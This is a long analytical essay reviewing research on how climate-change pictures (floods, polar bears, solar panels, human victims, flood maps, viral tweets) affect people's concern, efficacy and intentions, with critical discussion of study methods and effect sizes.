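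In the 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, the climate abruptly tips into a new ice age. O'Neill cites research by Thomas Lowe and colleagues, who found that people came out of the film significantly more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events less likely than before. A study that measured only concern would have missed the drop in perceived likelihood. Perhaps the film's disaster was so extravagant that it made real ones seem like fiction too.

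The main reply to the case against fear comes from health psychology, where Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975. According to the theory, a person who faces a threat judges both the danger (how bad it would be and how likely it is to reach her) and the remedy (whether she could carry it out, whether it would work, and what she would have to give up). Fear moves people to protect themselves when the remedy looks good. Otherwise, they tend to deny the danger or avoid thinking about it. A photograph of a flood shows only the danger, so Rogers would have predicted that it would do poorly at making people feel able to act. That poor result gives no reason to think the same photograph would fail beside clear instructions for protecting a house.

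The reply seems right, but it applies more easily to some climate actions than to others. A smoker frightened by a picture of a diseased lung can help her own lungs by quitting. A householder frightened by a picture of a flooded street can protect her own hall by fitting a barrier to her front door. But if she insulates her loft to cut emissions, her street will flood as often as before unless millions of other people cut their emissions too. O'Neill similarly notes in her review that acting on climate change often brings no direct personal benefit of the kind that health campaigns can promise.

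The wording of the efficacy statement hides this difficulty, because "I can do something about climate change" combines the belief that I could carry out some action with the belief that it would make a difference. Someone may be certain that she can insulate her loft but doubt that doing so will affect the climate. She might rank the insulation picture high or low, depending on which belief she had in mind. To test Rogers's theory properly, a researcher would need a separate statement for each belief.

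### Can one picture do both?

In 2013 O'Neill and colleagues wrote that "few, if any" pictures seem both to make climate change feel important and to make people feel able to act. In slides for a class in Norwich in September 2025, O'Neill wrote more firmly that pictures appear to do one or the other, "but not both".

The two sorts are separate, so the grid doesn't force this result. Ann could put the solar panels at 2 both times. Pictures of politicians came near the bottom on salience everywhere, and on both measures in several countries, so a low place in one sort doesn't guarantee a high place in the other.

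The choice of pictures is a more serious problem. The researchers used pictures that newspapers had printed, and newspapers tend to show damage and wind farms in separate photographs. O'Neill notes that they rarely showed anyone cutting emissions or adapting to climate change at home. A picture of neighbours raising their houses on stilts after a flood might well make people feel both that the problem is serious and that something can be done. If the study included few such pictures, participants had little chance of finding one. The 2013 result is good evidence about the newspaper photographs of its time, but it can't rule out that a different kind of photograph would produce both feelings.

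A 2016 experiment by Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman also provides direct evidence against the idea that impact pictures reduce efficacy. They showed mocked-up news stories to a large panel of Americans. O'Neill reports that a picture of large-scale flooding neither made the issue feel more important nor made people feel less able to act. Smokestacks didn't either, and a picture of a climate march changed neither feeling. Solar panels did make people feel more able to act, but in a story whose text discussed actions to address climate change. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pictures of solutions increase efficacy, but not the claim that pictures of damage reduce it.

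O'Neill suggests, plausibly, that the difference may come from the methods. In a Q-sort, people see all the pictures together and know which feeling the researcher is asking about. In the experiment, they saw a picture as part of a story, much as a newspaper reader does. People who compare pictures side by side can agree on the order even when every picture has only a tiny effect. Ann would put the flood at 2 whether it moved her much more than the melting ice did or only slightly more. Both sets of results can therefore be correct. If they are, a communicator can learn from the Q-sorts which picture to prefer, but not whether the choice will noticeably affect anyone.

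It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the pictures. Both measures depend on people reporting their own feelings, and a participant who knows that solar panels are considered a solution may put them at the top for that reason, without feeling more capable. The same participant might have put a card with the words "solar panels" in the same place. Researchers could easily check this by giving half the participants pictures and the other half written labels.

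*Affective Images of Climate Change* also found that the pictures people rated as most relevant to climate change were generally the ones they rated as most negative and most emotionally arousing. The picture rated most relevant showed polar bears on a small ice floe. weADAPT's *Climate Visuals* reports that the Climate Visuals project combined discussion groups with 32 people and a survey of 3,014. That project also found that powerful pictures of damage can leave people feeling hopeless.

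A communicator can also combine a picture with text or with other pictures. Hart and Feldman's solar panels appeared beside text about what to do, and an article could put a photograph of a flood above a paragraph on flood barriers. A slideshow could show the flood and then the barrier. The order may matter, since *Affective integration in climate change communication* reports that later pictures in a sequence count for more in people's overall feelings (a recency effect), as do unpleasant ones (a negativity bias). That would favour ending on the barrier, although the flood would still weigh heavily. The study measured how the pictures made people feel, which is related to feeling able to act but not the same. O'Neill has called for more tests of complete news items, including headlines and text, because that is how people normally see these pictures.

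She advises choosing a picture according to what the audience lacks. People who have taken little interest in climate change may respond to pictures of its impacts, while people who are already interested may get more from pictures of renewable energy. This advice is sensible even if the effects are small, and it works well for a leaflet that goes only to a charity's members. It is harder to apply to a newspaper's front page, which reaches both groups and usually has room for only one large photograph.

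## Do human faces and local damage move people more than distant wildlife?

In January 2016 Climate Outreach advised campaigners to look beyond polar bears and melting ice and to use photographs of real people, including people dealing with floods near the viewer's home. The research behind this advice only partly supports it. In a survey of 3,014 people, a picture of a polar bear made viewers want to change their own behaviour more than any of the 23 other pictures, including one of a man in danger in a flood.

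An editor who replaces a picture of a polar bear on a floe with one of a flooded neighbour makes the victim human and brings the damage closer, and may also replace a whole threatened species with one person. If the new picture moves readers more, the editor can't tell which change made the difference. These changes don't have to go together. A picture could show a hungry child on another continent or a hedgehog in a parched garden nearby, either alone or in a group.

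### A survey and four discussion groups

Corner, Webster and Teriete describe Climate Outreach's project, Climate Visuals, in a report for campaigners and journalists. Daniel Chapman, a psychologist who worked on the survey, published a more technical account with three colleagues in 2016. That account is also a chapter of his 2018 dissertation, *Three Investigations into the Dynamics and Implications of Identity-Protective Cognition*.

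The team began with discussion groups, two in London with 18 people and two in Berlin with 14. It recruited participants through online advertisements and paid them £35 or €45 each. Most of the Berliners were students or postgraduates. The groups talked about their values first and then looked at photographs without captions, from a stock of 49. Nobody brought up climate change before the facilitator did. People were more worried about refugees, poverty and the cost of housing.

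For the survey, a market research firm questioned about 1,000 adults in each of Britain, Germany and the United States. Each person saw six photographs of one randomly chosen kind: causes of climate change (such as smokestacks), impacts (such as floods) or solutions (such as solar panels). The table gives Chapman's averages for five of the questions.

| Question | Causes | Impacts | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
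| How does it make you feel? (−5 to +5) | −1.68 | −1.14 | +1.21 |
| Does it make you want to change your behaviour? (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.36 | 2.98 |
| Does it make you support climate policy? (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.84 | 4.36 |
| Would you share it? (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.40 | 3.09 |
| Do you understand it? (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.55 |

Corner and colleagues write that people were "moved more" by impacts than by causes or solutions. That is true of what people said they would do, but the pictures of causes upset them more than the pictures of impacts did. The impact pictures included a couple in their wedding clothes, and this touch of humour may have made the set less upsetting on average.

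The differences in willingness to act are also small. The survey included 3,014 people, enough to detect differences that a campaigner would never notice. The kind of picture accounted for about a third of the variation in people's feelings but only 2.4% of the variation in whether they wanted to change their behaviour.

Pictures of solutions pleased people but did the least to make them want to act. People can feel able to do something without wanting to do it, which may explain why solar panels and insulation still ranked high for efficacy in the Q-sorts. Chapman and his colleagues also suggest that, because their solution pictures mostly showed other people taking action, viewers may have concluded that they no longer needed to.

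### The bear against the human faces

Everyone who saw the impact pictures saw a flood in their own country, a polar bear and a glacier. They also saw the wedding couple, a man caught in a flood in Pakistan, and a child in the Pacific island nation of Tuvalu using a sign to ask the world for help. Because the same people rated both the bear and the human faces, this is the study's most direct comparison of the two.

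The bear ranked first of the 24 pictures for how much people wanted to change their behaviour. The child came 11th, the man 14th and the couple 17th. All three ranked below the glacier, which came eighth, and all of the local floods.

I would be wrong to read this as proof that people care more about bears than about people.

The likelier explanation is that viewers couldn't see what the human pictures had to do with climate change. The bear also ranked first for understanding, while the child, the man and the couple ranked 16th, 17th and 18th. People who felt they understood the pictures tended to want to change their behaviour (a correlation of 0.60).

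A photo of a man up to his neck in water might show a victim of climate change, of bad drainage or of an ordinary monsoon. In Climate Outreach's *Digital media changing how climate change is visualised*, a researcher notes that people who hear the words "climate change" mostly say they picture melting ice and rising temperatures and seas, and few mention a person. A caption would therefore help the photo of the man much more than the one of the bear, and with a caption the man's photo might have ranked a good deal higher.

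The discussion groups reacted strongly to him. One participant found the picture "really heartbreaking" because he was alone. The groups also responded to a Nigerian man who looks straight into the camera and gestures at a fire behind him, although few participants understood what was happening. Polar bears annoyed many of the same people. One said that seeing another bear was like seeing a bad advertisement.

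Both results could be right, because the survey respondents gave a quick answer about one picture, while the discussion groups talked about dozens for two hours. Someone scrolling past a headline is probably more like the survey respondents. The discussions are also weak evidence that the public is tired of polar bears, since they involved only 32 people in four groups, who may have encouraged one another's irritation.

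In 2022 Climate Visuals and its partners tested 17 pictures in Germany with six focus groups and a representative survey. They concluded that polar bears are "iconic, but not sufficiently compelling" and that pictures of families and children can help people relate to climate impacts. This is stronger evidence for the advice to show people than the 2016 survey was, at least for Germany.

### What the seven principles rest on

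Climate Outreach condensed its findings into seven principles. Some are based on the survey, and others mostly on what 32 people said in discussion groups. For two of the principles, the survey results partly contradict what the groups said.

| Principle | Survey | Discussion groups |
|---|---|---|
| Show real people, not staged photographs | Mixed: politicians did badly, but a staged picture of children did well | Main support |
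| Tell new stories | Familiar pictures rated highest | Main support |
| Show causes at scale | Busy roads did better than a man eating meat | Rejected a picture of one family's car |
| Impacts are emotionally powerful | Highest for willingness to act | Moved some people and overwhelmed others |
| Show local but serious impacts | Local floods did well | Divided |
| Be very careful with protest pictures | One picture, rated low | Strong support |
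| Understand your audience | Main support | Little evidence |

By far the strongest finding from the groups was that participants disliked staged photographs. They laughed at a picture of a smiling family watching a man fit draught excluders, and called one of schoolchildren celebrating their new solar panels "gimmicky". They preferred a picture of a man rolling out loft insulation because it looked like real work.

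In the survey, the picture of the children produced the most positive feelings of any picture and came sixth for making people want to change their behaviour. The picture of the man with the insulation came 18th. These results give a campaigner who wants a warm first reaction no reason to avoid the picture of the children. The groups' complaint may still matter to an organisation that needs people to trust it for years, but the survey didn't measure trust.

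Pictures of politicians did badly by either method. Those of Barack Obama and David Cameron came last for making people want to change their behaviour, and a German participant said that such pictures "make me almost vomit". Angela Merkel's picture did slightly better, perhaps because it showed her looking at a wind farm from an aircraft window rather than posing.

The warning about protests rests on one survey picture, of a man with his face painted blue, which ranked 21st. People who accepted climate change liked it no more than sceptics did. The groups saw more protest pictures and disliked most of them, except those of protesters whom climate change had directly harmed. The survey picture alone can't show how the public would react to a farmers' march or a vigil after a flood.

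Political differences appear mainly in the survey. Most pictures that did well overall did so with people on both the left and the right. But right-leaning people were more likely than left-leaning people to want to change their behaviour after seeing German or American motorways, a British flood, Canadian-style tar sands or loft insulation.

Pictures of solutions gave people on both sides positive feelings, but Chapman's analysis makes them less attractive for a divided audience. After seeing them, people who already accepted climate change became less eager to act, while sceptics stayed about the same. Sceptics usually expressed less desire to act than other people did, so this nearly closed the gap.

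### Do people only want to help the bear?

Climate Outreach acknowledges that polar bears make people want to act, but "more to help the polar bear" than to deal with the cause of the melting. This is a serious objection, since a donation to a wildlife charity does little to reduce emissions. However, the Climate Visuals report offers little evidence for it. Only a minority in the discussion groups felt moved by the bears, and one of them said they might donate "for the polar bear thingy, but not for global warming".

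An American experiment suggests otherwise. In *Portraying the Perils to Polar Bears*, Swim and Bloodhart (2015) showed 241 adults a message about polar bears harmed by climate change. They encouraged some people to imagine how the bears felt and others to stay detached. Those who empathised were more willing to give money to environmental activist groups, whether or not they were environmentalists. Swim and Bloodhart also looked for the backlash against sad pictures that other writers had warned about, and found none.

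So sympathy for a bear can lead to support for climate campaigners. The experiment doesn't show whether a human victim would have won them more support, because it compared two ways of looking at bears. It also relied on telling people to empathise, which a poster can't easily do.

Empathy may also work differently with pictures of people. NAAEE's *Activating empathy increases environmental concern*, a summary from an association of environmental educators, describes an experiment with photographs of harmed animals and of people in nature. Viewers who took the animals' perspective became more concerned about other living things. With the pictures of people, viewers who stayed detached showed more of that concern than those who took the person's perspective, probably because they looked at the landscape while the others imagined the person's feelings. A human face can apparently draw attention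 away from the surroundings, which is a problem if the picture is meant to show them.

The bear has also done well against more technical symbols. In *An iconic approach for representing climate change*, O'Neill and Hulme (2009) looked for icons that would engage people enough to help them cut their own emissions. Icons chosen by experts, such as a shutdown of the thermohaline circulation (ocean currents driven by differences in heat and salt), failed to engage non-experts, while those chosen by non-experts, including the polar bear, engaged people better. But a bear needs far less explaining than an ocean current, so this result gives little idea of how the bear would compare with a photograph of a person.

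### Near or far

The argument for local pictures is that a flood in a familiar street should make climate change feel less distant. In the Climate Visuals survey's ranking of how much each picture made people want to change their behaviour, the German flood came third, the American flood fifth and the British flood tenth, all ahead of the man in Pakistan.

Those ranks are hard to interpret because only Germans rated the German flood, and Germans gave higher ratings than the British did to nearly everything. The local flood pictures were also much easier to recognise as being about climate change than the Pakistani one. A fair test would use the same kind of scene and person each time and change only the place name in the caption.

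In the discussion groups, some people said that a British flood made the danger feel immediate. Others thought it looked trivial, because the victim lived in a rich country and the insurance would pay. One participant thought it "really selfish" to feel sorrier for Westerners. O'Neill and Hulme found a similar objection in 2009, when participants dismissed local icons because they would "only affect locals".

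Communicators particularly hope to reach the political right with local pictures. Corner and colleagues say in their summary that people on the right had flatter emotional reactions to distant impacts. Yet they also report that people on the right reacted flatly to the picture of the British flood, even though they said they would share it and change their behaviour. Feelings and intentions don't always match, so a communicator has to decide which matters.

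Some researchers have tried to make climate change feel less distant by using more concrete pictures. They rely on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in abstract terms and about near things in detail. If this also works in reverse, a detailed picture might make climate change feel closer. For example, a photograph of one flooded kitchen is more concrete than a drawing of a burning globe.

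In *Abstract or concrete?*, Duan, Takahashi and Zwickle (2019) showed 402 people either abstract or concrete pictures, and the pictures put viewers into the matching frame of mind. The same researchers ran two more online experiments for *Refining the Application of Construal Level Theory* (2021). Concrete pictures made people feel that climate change was closer to them in place, in time and socially, which made them more willing to cut emissions.

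But in *How Effective Are Concrete and Abstract Climate Change Images?*, a study of 448 American adults, concrete pictures did not directly increase concern or the intention to act. They even seemed to backfire among people with weak environmental values, people who felt unable to help, and conservatives, so vivid local scenes may not help win conservatives over.

Other work on psychological distance has had equally mixed results. *Whose house is on fire* reports inconsistent effects from experiments meant to make climate change feel closer in time and socially. Keller notes in a doctoral thesis that recent reviews have also found the evidence inconsistent.

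A photograph of a thin bear on a gravel beach is as concrete as one of a man on a flooded road, though it shows a more distant place. So even clear evidence that concrete pictures work better wouldn't show that pictures of people work better than pictures of bears.

### One victim or many

The *identifiable victim effect* is people's tendency to respond more to one named or pictured person than to a number of people. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known experiment on it in 2007. They paid people to fill in a questionnaire, then let them donate some of the money to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph. A second group read statistics about hunger in Africa. The first group gave about twice as much as the second. A third group received both Rokia's story and the statistics, and gave much less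 than the first group.

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013) sets out several possible reasons why people respond more to one victim than to many. One person may stir stronger feelings than a group. It is easier to imagine being one person than being a million. A donor may also feel that $10 makes a real difference to a single child but almost none to a famine. And people who expect to be asked to help many victims may suppress their feelings in advance to avoid being overwhelmed.

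The evidence for this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the results of earlier studies and found a real but very small average effect, a correlation of about 0.05. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment online with about a thousand people and found no effect. Their participants made hypothetical donations, while the original ones gave real money, so the new result doesn't prove that the first was a fluke. But campaigners can't count on showing one face to double donations.

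Markowitz and Slovic's team tested the same idea on animals. They asked 212 American students to imagine that they had just found $10 when someone from a group called "Save the Polar Bears" handed them a letter. Half saw a picture of one named adult bear and read about its troubles. The other half saw a montage of bears and read about the species. On average the two letters did equally well. The named bear did better only among students who didn't call themselves environmentalists.

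State of the Planet (2013), summarizing the research, reports the larger donations for the single bear without this restriction. It also describes another experiment with real money, in which donations to the World Wildlife Fund fell, again among non-environmentalists, as the number of pandas in need rose from one to eight.

An experiment about storks suggests that large numbers can make people less generous. Markowitz and colleagues told 181 students that a hurricane had destroyed the birds' breeding platforms and that volunteers wanted to rebuild 450 of them. Non-environmentalists offered an average of $14.46 when they believed there were 1,100 storks, but $9.49 for the same work when they believed there were 25,000. Environmentalists offered about $18 or $19 in both cases.

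It makes sense that committed people would be less sensitive to how an appeal presents the victims, and the researchers predicted this pattern before running the studies. But the subgroups were small, all three samples were American, and the bear and stork donations were imaginary.

In Markowitz's experiment, the single bear made a difference to the students with no environmental commitment. This complicates the common criticism that polar bear pictures tend to reach only people who already love wildlife. *Beyond polar bears*, a news article about the geographer Kate Manzo's research, makes that criticism, but also quotes her as saying that a lone bear "wins hands down" at provoking pity and charitable giving.

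A lone victim may be the wrong choice when campaigners want something other than donations. Markowitz and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Sol Hart, in which information about the harm to all polar bears produced more support for environmental policies than information about one bear did. The participants' response was reasonable, because a donation can feed one animal, but a law on emissions addresses a problem that affects all of them.

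Scientific American's *Reducing Climate Change by Making It Less Abstract* cites a striking case from outside the laboratory, the 2015 photograph of a drowned Syrian child on a Turkish beach. The refugee statistics were already well known, but concern surged only after the picture appeared. The example is powerful, but newspapers printed many other photographs of refugees that year that hardly anyone remembers.

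### The people in the pictures

Unlike polar bears, people can object to how climate pictures portray them. Manzo has criticised climate campaigns for showing people in poor countries only as victims, as old famine appeals did. A series of such pictures shows viewers that these people suffer, but not that they have built sea walls and lobbied governments.

Manzo's objection is hard to reconcile with the research on what moves people. The London and Berlin groups were most affected by the frightened man in Nigeria and the man in the Pakistani flood, and some were unmoved by a British flood victim who had insurance. A campaigner who chose pictures by these reactions would end up with the kind Manzo objects to. Corner and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend printing the person's own words with the photograph, to show that he has something to say about his situation.

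Arctic peoples have the opposite complaint, that the famous pictures of their home leave them out. Inuit critics of the starving bear video made this point in 2018. In The Arctic Institute's *The Polar Bear is Dead, Long Live the Polar Bear!*, the historian Andrew Stuhl argues that dropping the bear doesn't solve the problem. Some scientists and journalists had begun to describe the Arctic as "the world's air conditioner" instead, which also leaves out the people who live there. Stuhl points to the Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who offers the human being as a better icon. She describes many of the same changes in the ice as climate scientists do, but she sees them as another case of people further south deciding how northerners live.

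Leaving people out of the picture also changes how viewers see the bear. Alaskans in villages such as Kaktovik both respect and fear polar bears, according to Climate Access, and they now meet more of them because the ice melts earlier and the bears spend longer on land. The writer compares the bears to the mountain lions that sometimes come into Seattle's suburbs, which no campaign against urban sprawl has used as a mascot. A photograph of a bear beside a school fence would show a climate impact on both people and animals, and the impact would be local for the people who live there.

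Showing people can create new problems. Climate Visuals warns that careless pictures of Indigenous communities in Central and South America can place the responsibility for saving the forests on those communities. After interviewing Indigenous leaders, photographers and others in ten countries, it recommended that communities help tell their own stories and control how they appear. An editor can follow this advice by hiring a local photographer and asking the people in the picture what the caption should say.

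## Do climate pictures change opinions or behaviour?

A climate picture can change how people answer a survey a few minutes later, but the change is usually small, and a paragraph of text often has as much effect. Very few researchers have tested whether pictures change what people do.

The Q-sorts and the Climate Visuals survey relied on people's own reports of how pictures affected them, and people can be wrong about this. Someone may say that a photograph of a flood makes her want to drive less, even though her plans haven't changed. In a randomised experiment, researchers can measure a picture's effect without asking people to judge it themselves. They randomly assign each person to see a particular picture or none, then ask everyone the same questions. The groups should otherwise be alike, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the picture is the cause.

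### Solar panels beside three kinds of text

Hart and Feldman's experiment with mocked-up news stories is the main evidence that pictures of solar panels make people feel able to act. According to the University of Michigan's *Images in climate change stories spur readers to action* (2016), 1,575 people took part online in 2015. Each read a story with a picture of solar panels, a flood, a climate march or a smoking power station, or with no picture. The text covered the impacts of climate change, actions to address it, or both. That makes 15 versions, with about 105 readers each.

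Of the four pictures, only the one of solar panels increased efficacy compared with no picture. Text about actions also increased it compared with text about impacts alone. The university's press release doesn't give the size of either effect, and its headline is too strong for a study that measured intentions rather than behaviour.

Accounts of the solar panel result differ, which matters to anyone choosing a picture. The press release reports a *main effect*, the average difference a picture makes across all the texts. *The Perils and Promises of Using Online Survey Experiments* (Kingsland, 2023) attributes the result to solar panels combined with a call to action, much as O'Neill does. That would be an *interaction*, meaning that the picture's effect depends on the text beside it.

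Some invented scores for efficacy, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the difference.

| | No picture | Solar panels | Effect of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about impacts | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Text about actions | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

The main effect of the picture is the average of 0.0 and 0.6, or 0.3, and the interaction is the difference between them, or 0.6. An editor who knew only the main effect would expect solar panels to add 0.3 to a story about drowned villages, but in this example they add nothing.

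Interactions are also harder to detect. In a design with two texts and two picture conditions, the margin of error is twice as large for the interaction as for the main effect, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many people. If Hart and Feldman's groups were equal in size, about 315 people saw solar panels and 315 saw no picture. That gives a good chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). But testing whether the panels worked better beside text about actions than beside text about impacts involves only four groups of about 105. For the same chance of detection, the two effects would have to differ by more than half a standard deviation, which is a large difference for one news picture to make. The experiment is decent evidence that pictures of solar panels can increase efficacy, but weak evidence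 about whether that effect depends on the text.

The effect on intentions was indirect. The picture of solar panels increased efficacy, and people with more efficacy had stronger intentions to act. Only the picture was assigned at random, so some of the link between efficacy and intentions could exist because people who felt capable already cared more about the climate.

The same caution applies to *Is There Any Hope?* (Feldman and Hart, 2018), which showed a national American sample news pictures and texts about either the causes and impacts of climate change or actions to address it. Both pictures and texts about action could increase hope, and the texts also reduced fear and anger. This held across most of the political spectrum. Hope and fear in turn increased support for climate policies, by an amount that depended on people's politics. The Society for Risk Analysis (2017) adds that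 fear-provoking articles made people, especially conservatives, more willing to compromise.

This complicates the advice to concentrate on solutions. If fear also leads people to support climate policy, an article about solutions gains some support by raising hope and loses some by reducing fear. A picture of solar panels may avoid part of that loss, since the pictures increased hope without the same drop in fear.

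### Flood maps and the words around them

Kingsland's dissertation gives effect sizes for animated maps rather than photographs. In February 2021 he repeated and extended a 2017 experiment he had run with Toby Bolsen and Risa Palm. Both experiments used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 2017 experiment had 729 participants and the 2021 experiment had 1,050.

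One group read a short article warning that melting polar ice could raise the sea by 10 to 15 feet and force people to abandon whole coastal communities. Other groups read the same article and saw an animated map of an American city flooding as the sea rose by 15 feet. In 2021 one group saw maps of two cities. A control group saw neither the article nor a map. Everyone then said how badly they thought the rising sea would affect coastal communities, how concerned they were, and whether they thought climate change was happening. The table gives each group's average difference from the control group, in points. The 2021 answers were on seven-point scales.

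| Group | Bad effects, 2017 | Bad effects, 2021 | Concern, 2017 | Concern, 2021 | Belief, 2017 | Belief, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Article and Boston map | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Article and Miami map | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Article and Virginia Beach map | – | 0.61 | – | 0.23 | – | 0.21 |
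| Article and New Orleans map | – | 0.57 | – | 0.27 | – | 0.40 |
| Article and two maps | – | 0.41 | – | 0.05 | – | 0.20 |

Answers to the first question changed most, which isn't surprising, because the article had just told people that the effects of climate change would be bad. Answers to the broader question of whether climate change is happening changed less.

Kingsland concludes that the maps themselves had an effect. In 2021 the article alone didn't significantly increase belief in climate change, but the maps of Boston, Virginia Beach and New Orleans did. He used a lenient test, though, and only the result for the New Orleans map would pass the stricter one that most researchers use.

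More importantly, he compared each group with the control group, but measuring what the maps added requires comparing the people who saw them with the people who read only the article. In 2021, the five map groups scored on average 0.21 points above the control group on belief, and the article-only group scored 0.10 points above it. Each figure in that column has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.15, so a gap of 0.11 could easily be luck. On the other two questions, the article-only group did better than the average map group, and in 2017 it did better on all three. The maps may have helped in some cities, but these numbers are not good evidence that they helped in general.

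The Miami map did not increase concern or belief in either year. Kingsland suggests that people are used to hurricanes flooding Miami, while floods in the other cities are less familiar. But the New Orleans map had the largest effect on belief, and New Orleans has probably been the most famous flooded city in America since Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

Kingsland's experiment also can't show whether pictures and text reinforce each other, because nobody saw a map without the article. Testing that would take one group that sees only the text, one that sees only the picture, one that sees both, and one that sees neither.

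Opponents of climate policy often stress the uncertainty in climate science to cast doubt on what scientists agree about. In *Counteracting Climate Science Politicization With Effective Frames and Imagery*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) varied texts and pictures about flooding from rising seas, and about drought and wildfire from extreme heat. They found that pictures could counter the effects of such doubt on people's climate beliefs and behaviours. In a survey experiment, "behaviours" can mean little more than what people say or choose on a screen. The finding raises the possibility that a picture is most useful when readers also see an opposing message.

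These studies give conflicting results on how pictures and text combine. By O'Neill's and Kingsland's accounts, Hart and Feldman's solar panels worked together with text about action, while the flood maps added little to an article about floods. Both sets of pictures repeated their text, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. But the experiments measured different things, and efficacy may be easier to change than a belief that most people already hold. Even the control group in 2021 averaged 5.35 out of 7 on whether climate change was happening, which left little room for an increase. For now, editors with spare time should probably spend it on the text.

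In 2023 Hart, Feldman and three colleagues published a larger experiment with photographs of floods. Rutgers University, where Feldman works, reports that 4,408 American adults read a news article, and that the researchers varied the flood pictures and whether the article described the two main parties' positions on climate change. They wanted to know how this affected people's sense of the risks, their belief that people can tackle climate change together, and their intentions to take political action. They also asked whether the effect of a flood picture depends on the viewer's political ideology, which is another interaction that a large sample makes easier to detect.

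### A week after seeing the map

Most of these experiments measured people's answers within minutes. Kingsland also invited his participants back after seven days to answer the same questions. By then the article's effect on expectations of bad effects had roughly halved and the maps' effect had shrunk too, though the groups were still 0.26 to 0.41 points above the original control group. The article's effect on concern had fallen from 0.26 to 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the Boston map's effect on concern had disappeared.

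Oddly, the Virginia Beach map's effect on belief in climate change rose from 0.21 to 0.45 points, and the New Orleans map's effect rose from 0.40 to 0.53. Kingsland takes results like these as an early sign that the effects of pictures last longer than those of text.

The maps seemed to persuade people more a week later than on the day they saw them. A change in who answered is a likelier explanation than a delayed effect. The follow-up analysis includes 786 people, down from 1,050, and compares those who returned with the control group's answers from the first week. If people who accept climate change were more willing to take a second survey about it, the loss of sceptics alone would make the map groups seem persuaded. Kingsland suspects this happened with another strange result, a rise in concern among people who had seen two maps, but the same suspicion should apply to the results he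 likes.

Research on other political messages also suggests that the effects fade. Kingsland cites a 2003 study by Druckman and Nelson in which the effects had diminished after ten days, and other studies in which they had weakened or vanished within about three weeks. Repeating a message can make its effects last longer, and competing messages can weaken them.

This makes it hard to apply the experiments to the polar bear. Many people have seen bears on floes dozens of times over twenty years, in films and advertisements as well as the news. An experiment with one picture can't measure the effect of all that exposure. It may also exaggerate the effect of one more picture, because survey participants look at it without the many other things that would usually be on the page.

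### Likes and shares on Twitter

Social media let researchers observe how people respond to pictures without asking them. Adetola's *How Social Media Images Can Make Us Care About Climate Change* summarises a study by Bienvenido León of the University of Navarra and his colleagues of 380 pictures from a year of Twitter's "top tweets" about climate change. People appeared in 52% of the pictures, and 31% showed someone identifiable, such as a politician or an actor. Pictures of ordinary people averaged 219 likes and 70 retweets, against 159 and 59 for pictures of well-known people. León's team recommends showing real people, telling a story, and choosing local scenes and people directly affected by climate change.

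However, these averages depend heavily on one picture. It showed two Liverpool football fans in Uganda carrying trees to plant, and it got 4,162 likes, the most of any picture. The percentages imply that only about 80 pictures showed people who weren't well known. Without the Liverpool fans, the average for ordinary people would drop from 219 likes to 169 at most, which is hardly more than the average for well-known people. Many of the picture's likes probably came from Liverpool supporters who would have liked it even without the trees.

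Bravo, Silva Luna and Walter (2025), in *Viral climate imagery*, studied much more popular tweets. For every month from 2019 to 2022, they took the ten most liked and retweeted tweets with pictures about climate change. The resulting 480 tweets contained 662 pictures and averaged more than 24,000 likes each.

| What the picture showed | Share of viral pictures |
|---|---|
| People of any kind | 62.2% |
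| Consequences of climate change | 26.1% |
| Politicians | 16.9% |
| Celebrities | 14.2% |
| Causes of climate change | 10.4% |
| Efforts to limit or adapt to climate change | 10.0% |
| Protesters | 8.5% |
| Animals of any kind | 5.6% |
| Greta Thunberg | 2.4% |

In the Q-sorts, pictures of politicians and celebrities came near the bottom for making climate change feel important, but they are among the most common subjects here. This is good evidence that a picture can be popular without making climate change feel important. For example, followers may like a picture of a celebrity because they like the celebrity.

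The researchers selected only tweets that had gone viral, so the table can't show what makes a picture spread. Pictures of solutions may be rare because users ignore them or because few people post them. To find out, researchers would have to include tweets that didn't go viral. The accounts that posted the viral tweets also had unusually many followers. American accounts dominated, as did media organisations and political figures, though this is partly because the researchers searched only for the English words "climate change".

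*Global Dynamics of Climate Change Imagery*, a far larger study published in December 2025, used automated analysis to examine how different visual frames influence users' emotional responses and engagement. It covered several languages and more than three million pictures posted on Twitter, now X, between 2019 and 2022. A collection that size should include many pictures that nobody liked, which the study of viral tweets lacks.

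But nobody can look at three million pictures, so the researchers depend on software. *Deep Learning for Climate Action* (Prasse, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three AI models judged the mood of 500 popular climate pictures from Twitter. The models labelled each picture positive, neutral or negative, and their labels matched those of human judges on 42%, 56% and 60% of the pictures. The humans had called 229 of the 500 neutral, so a program that answered "neutral" every time would have scored 46%, more than the worst of the three. The models also labelled too many pictures positive. One chose that label for 293 pictures, while the humans chose it for only 122. Newer models should do better, and recognising a wind turbine is easier than judging a mood, but large automated studies of emotion still need this sort of check before anyone relies on them.

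Likes wouldn't measure persuasion even if the software were perfect. Someone who has worried about the climate for years may click "like" on a photograph of a wildfire without changing her mind about anything, while a sceptic may begin to doubt his position after seeing it but not react online. Platforms also tend to show popular posts to more people, so early likes can lead to more likes.

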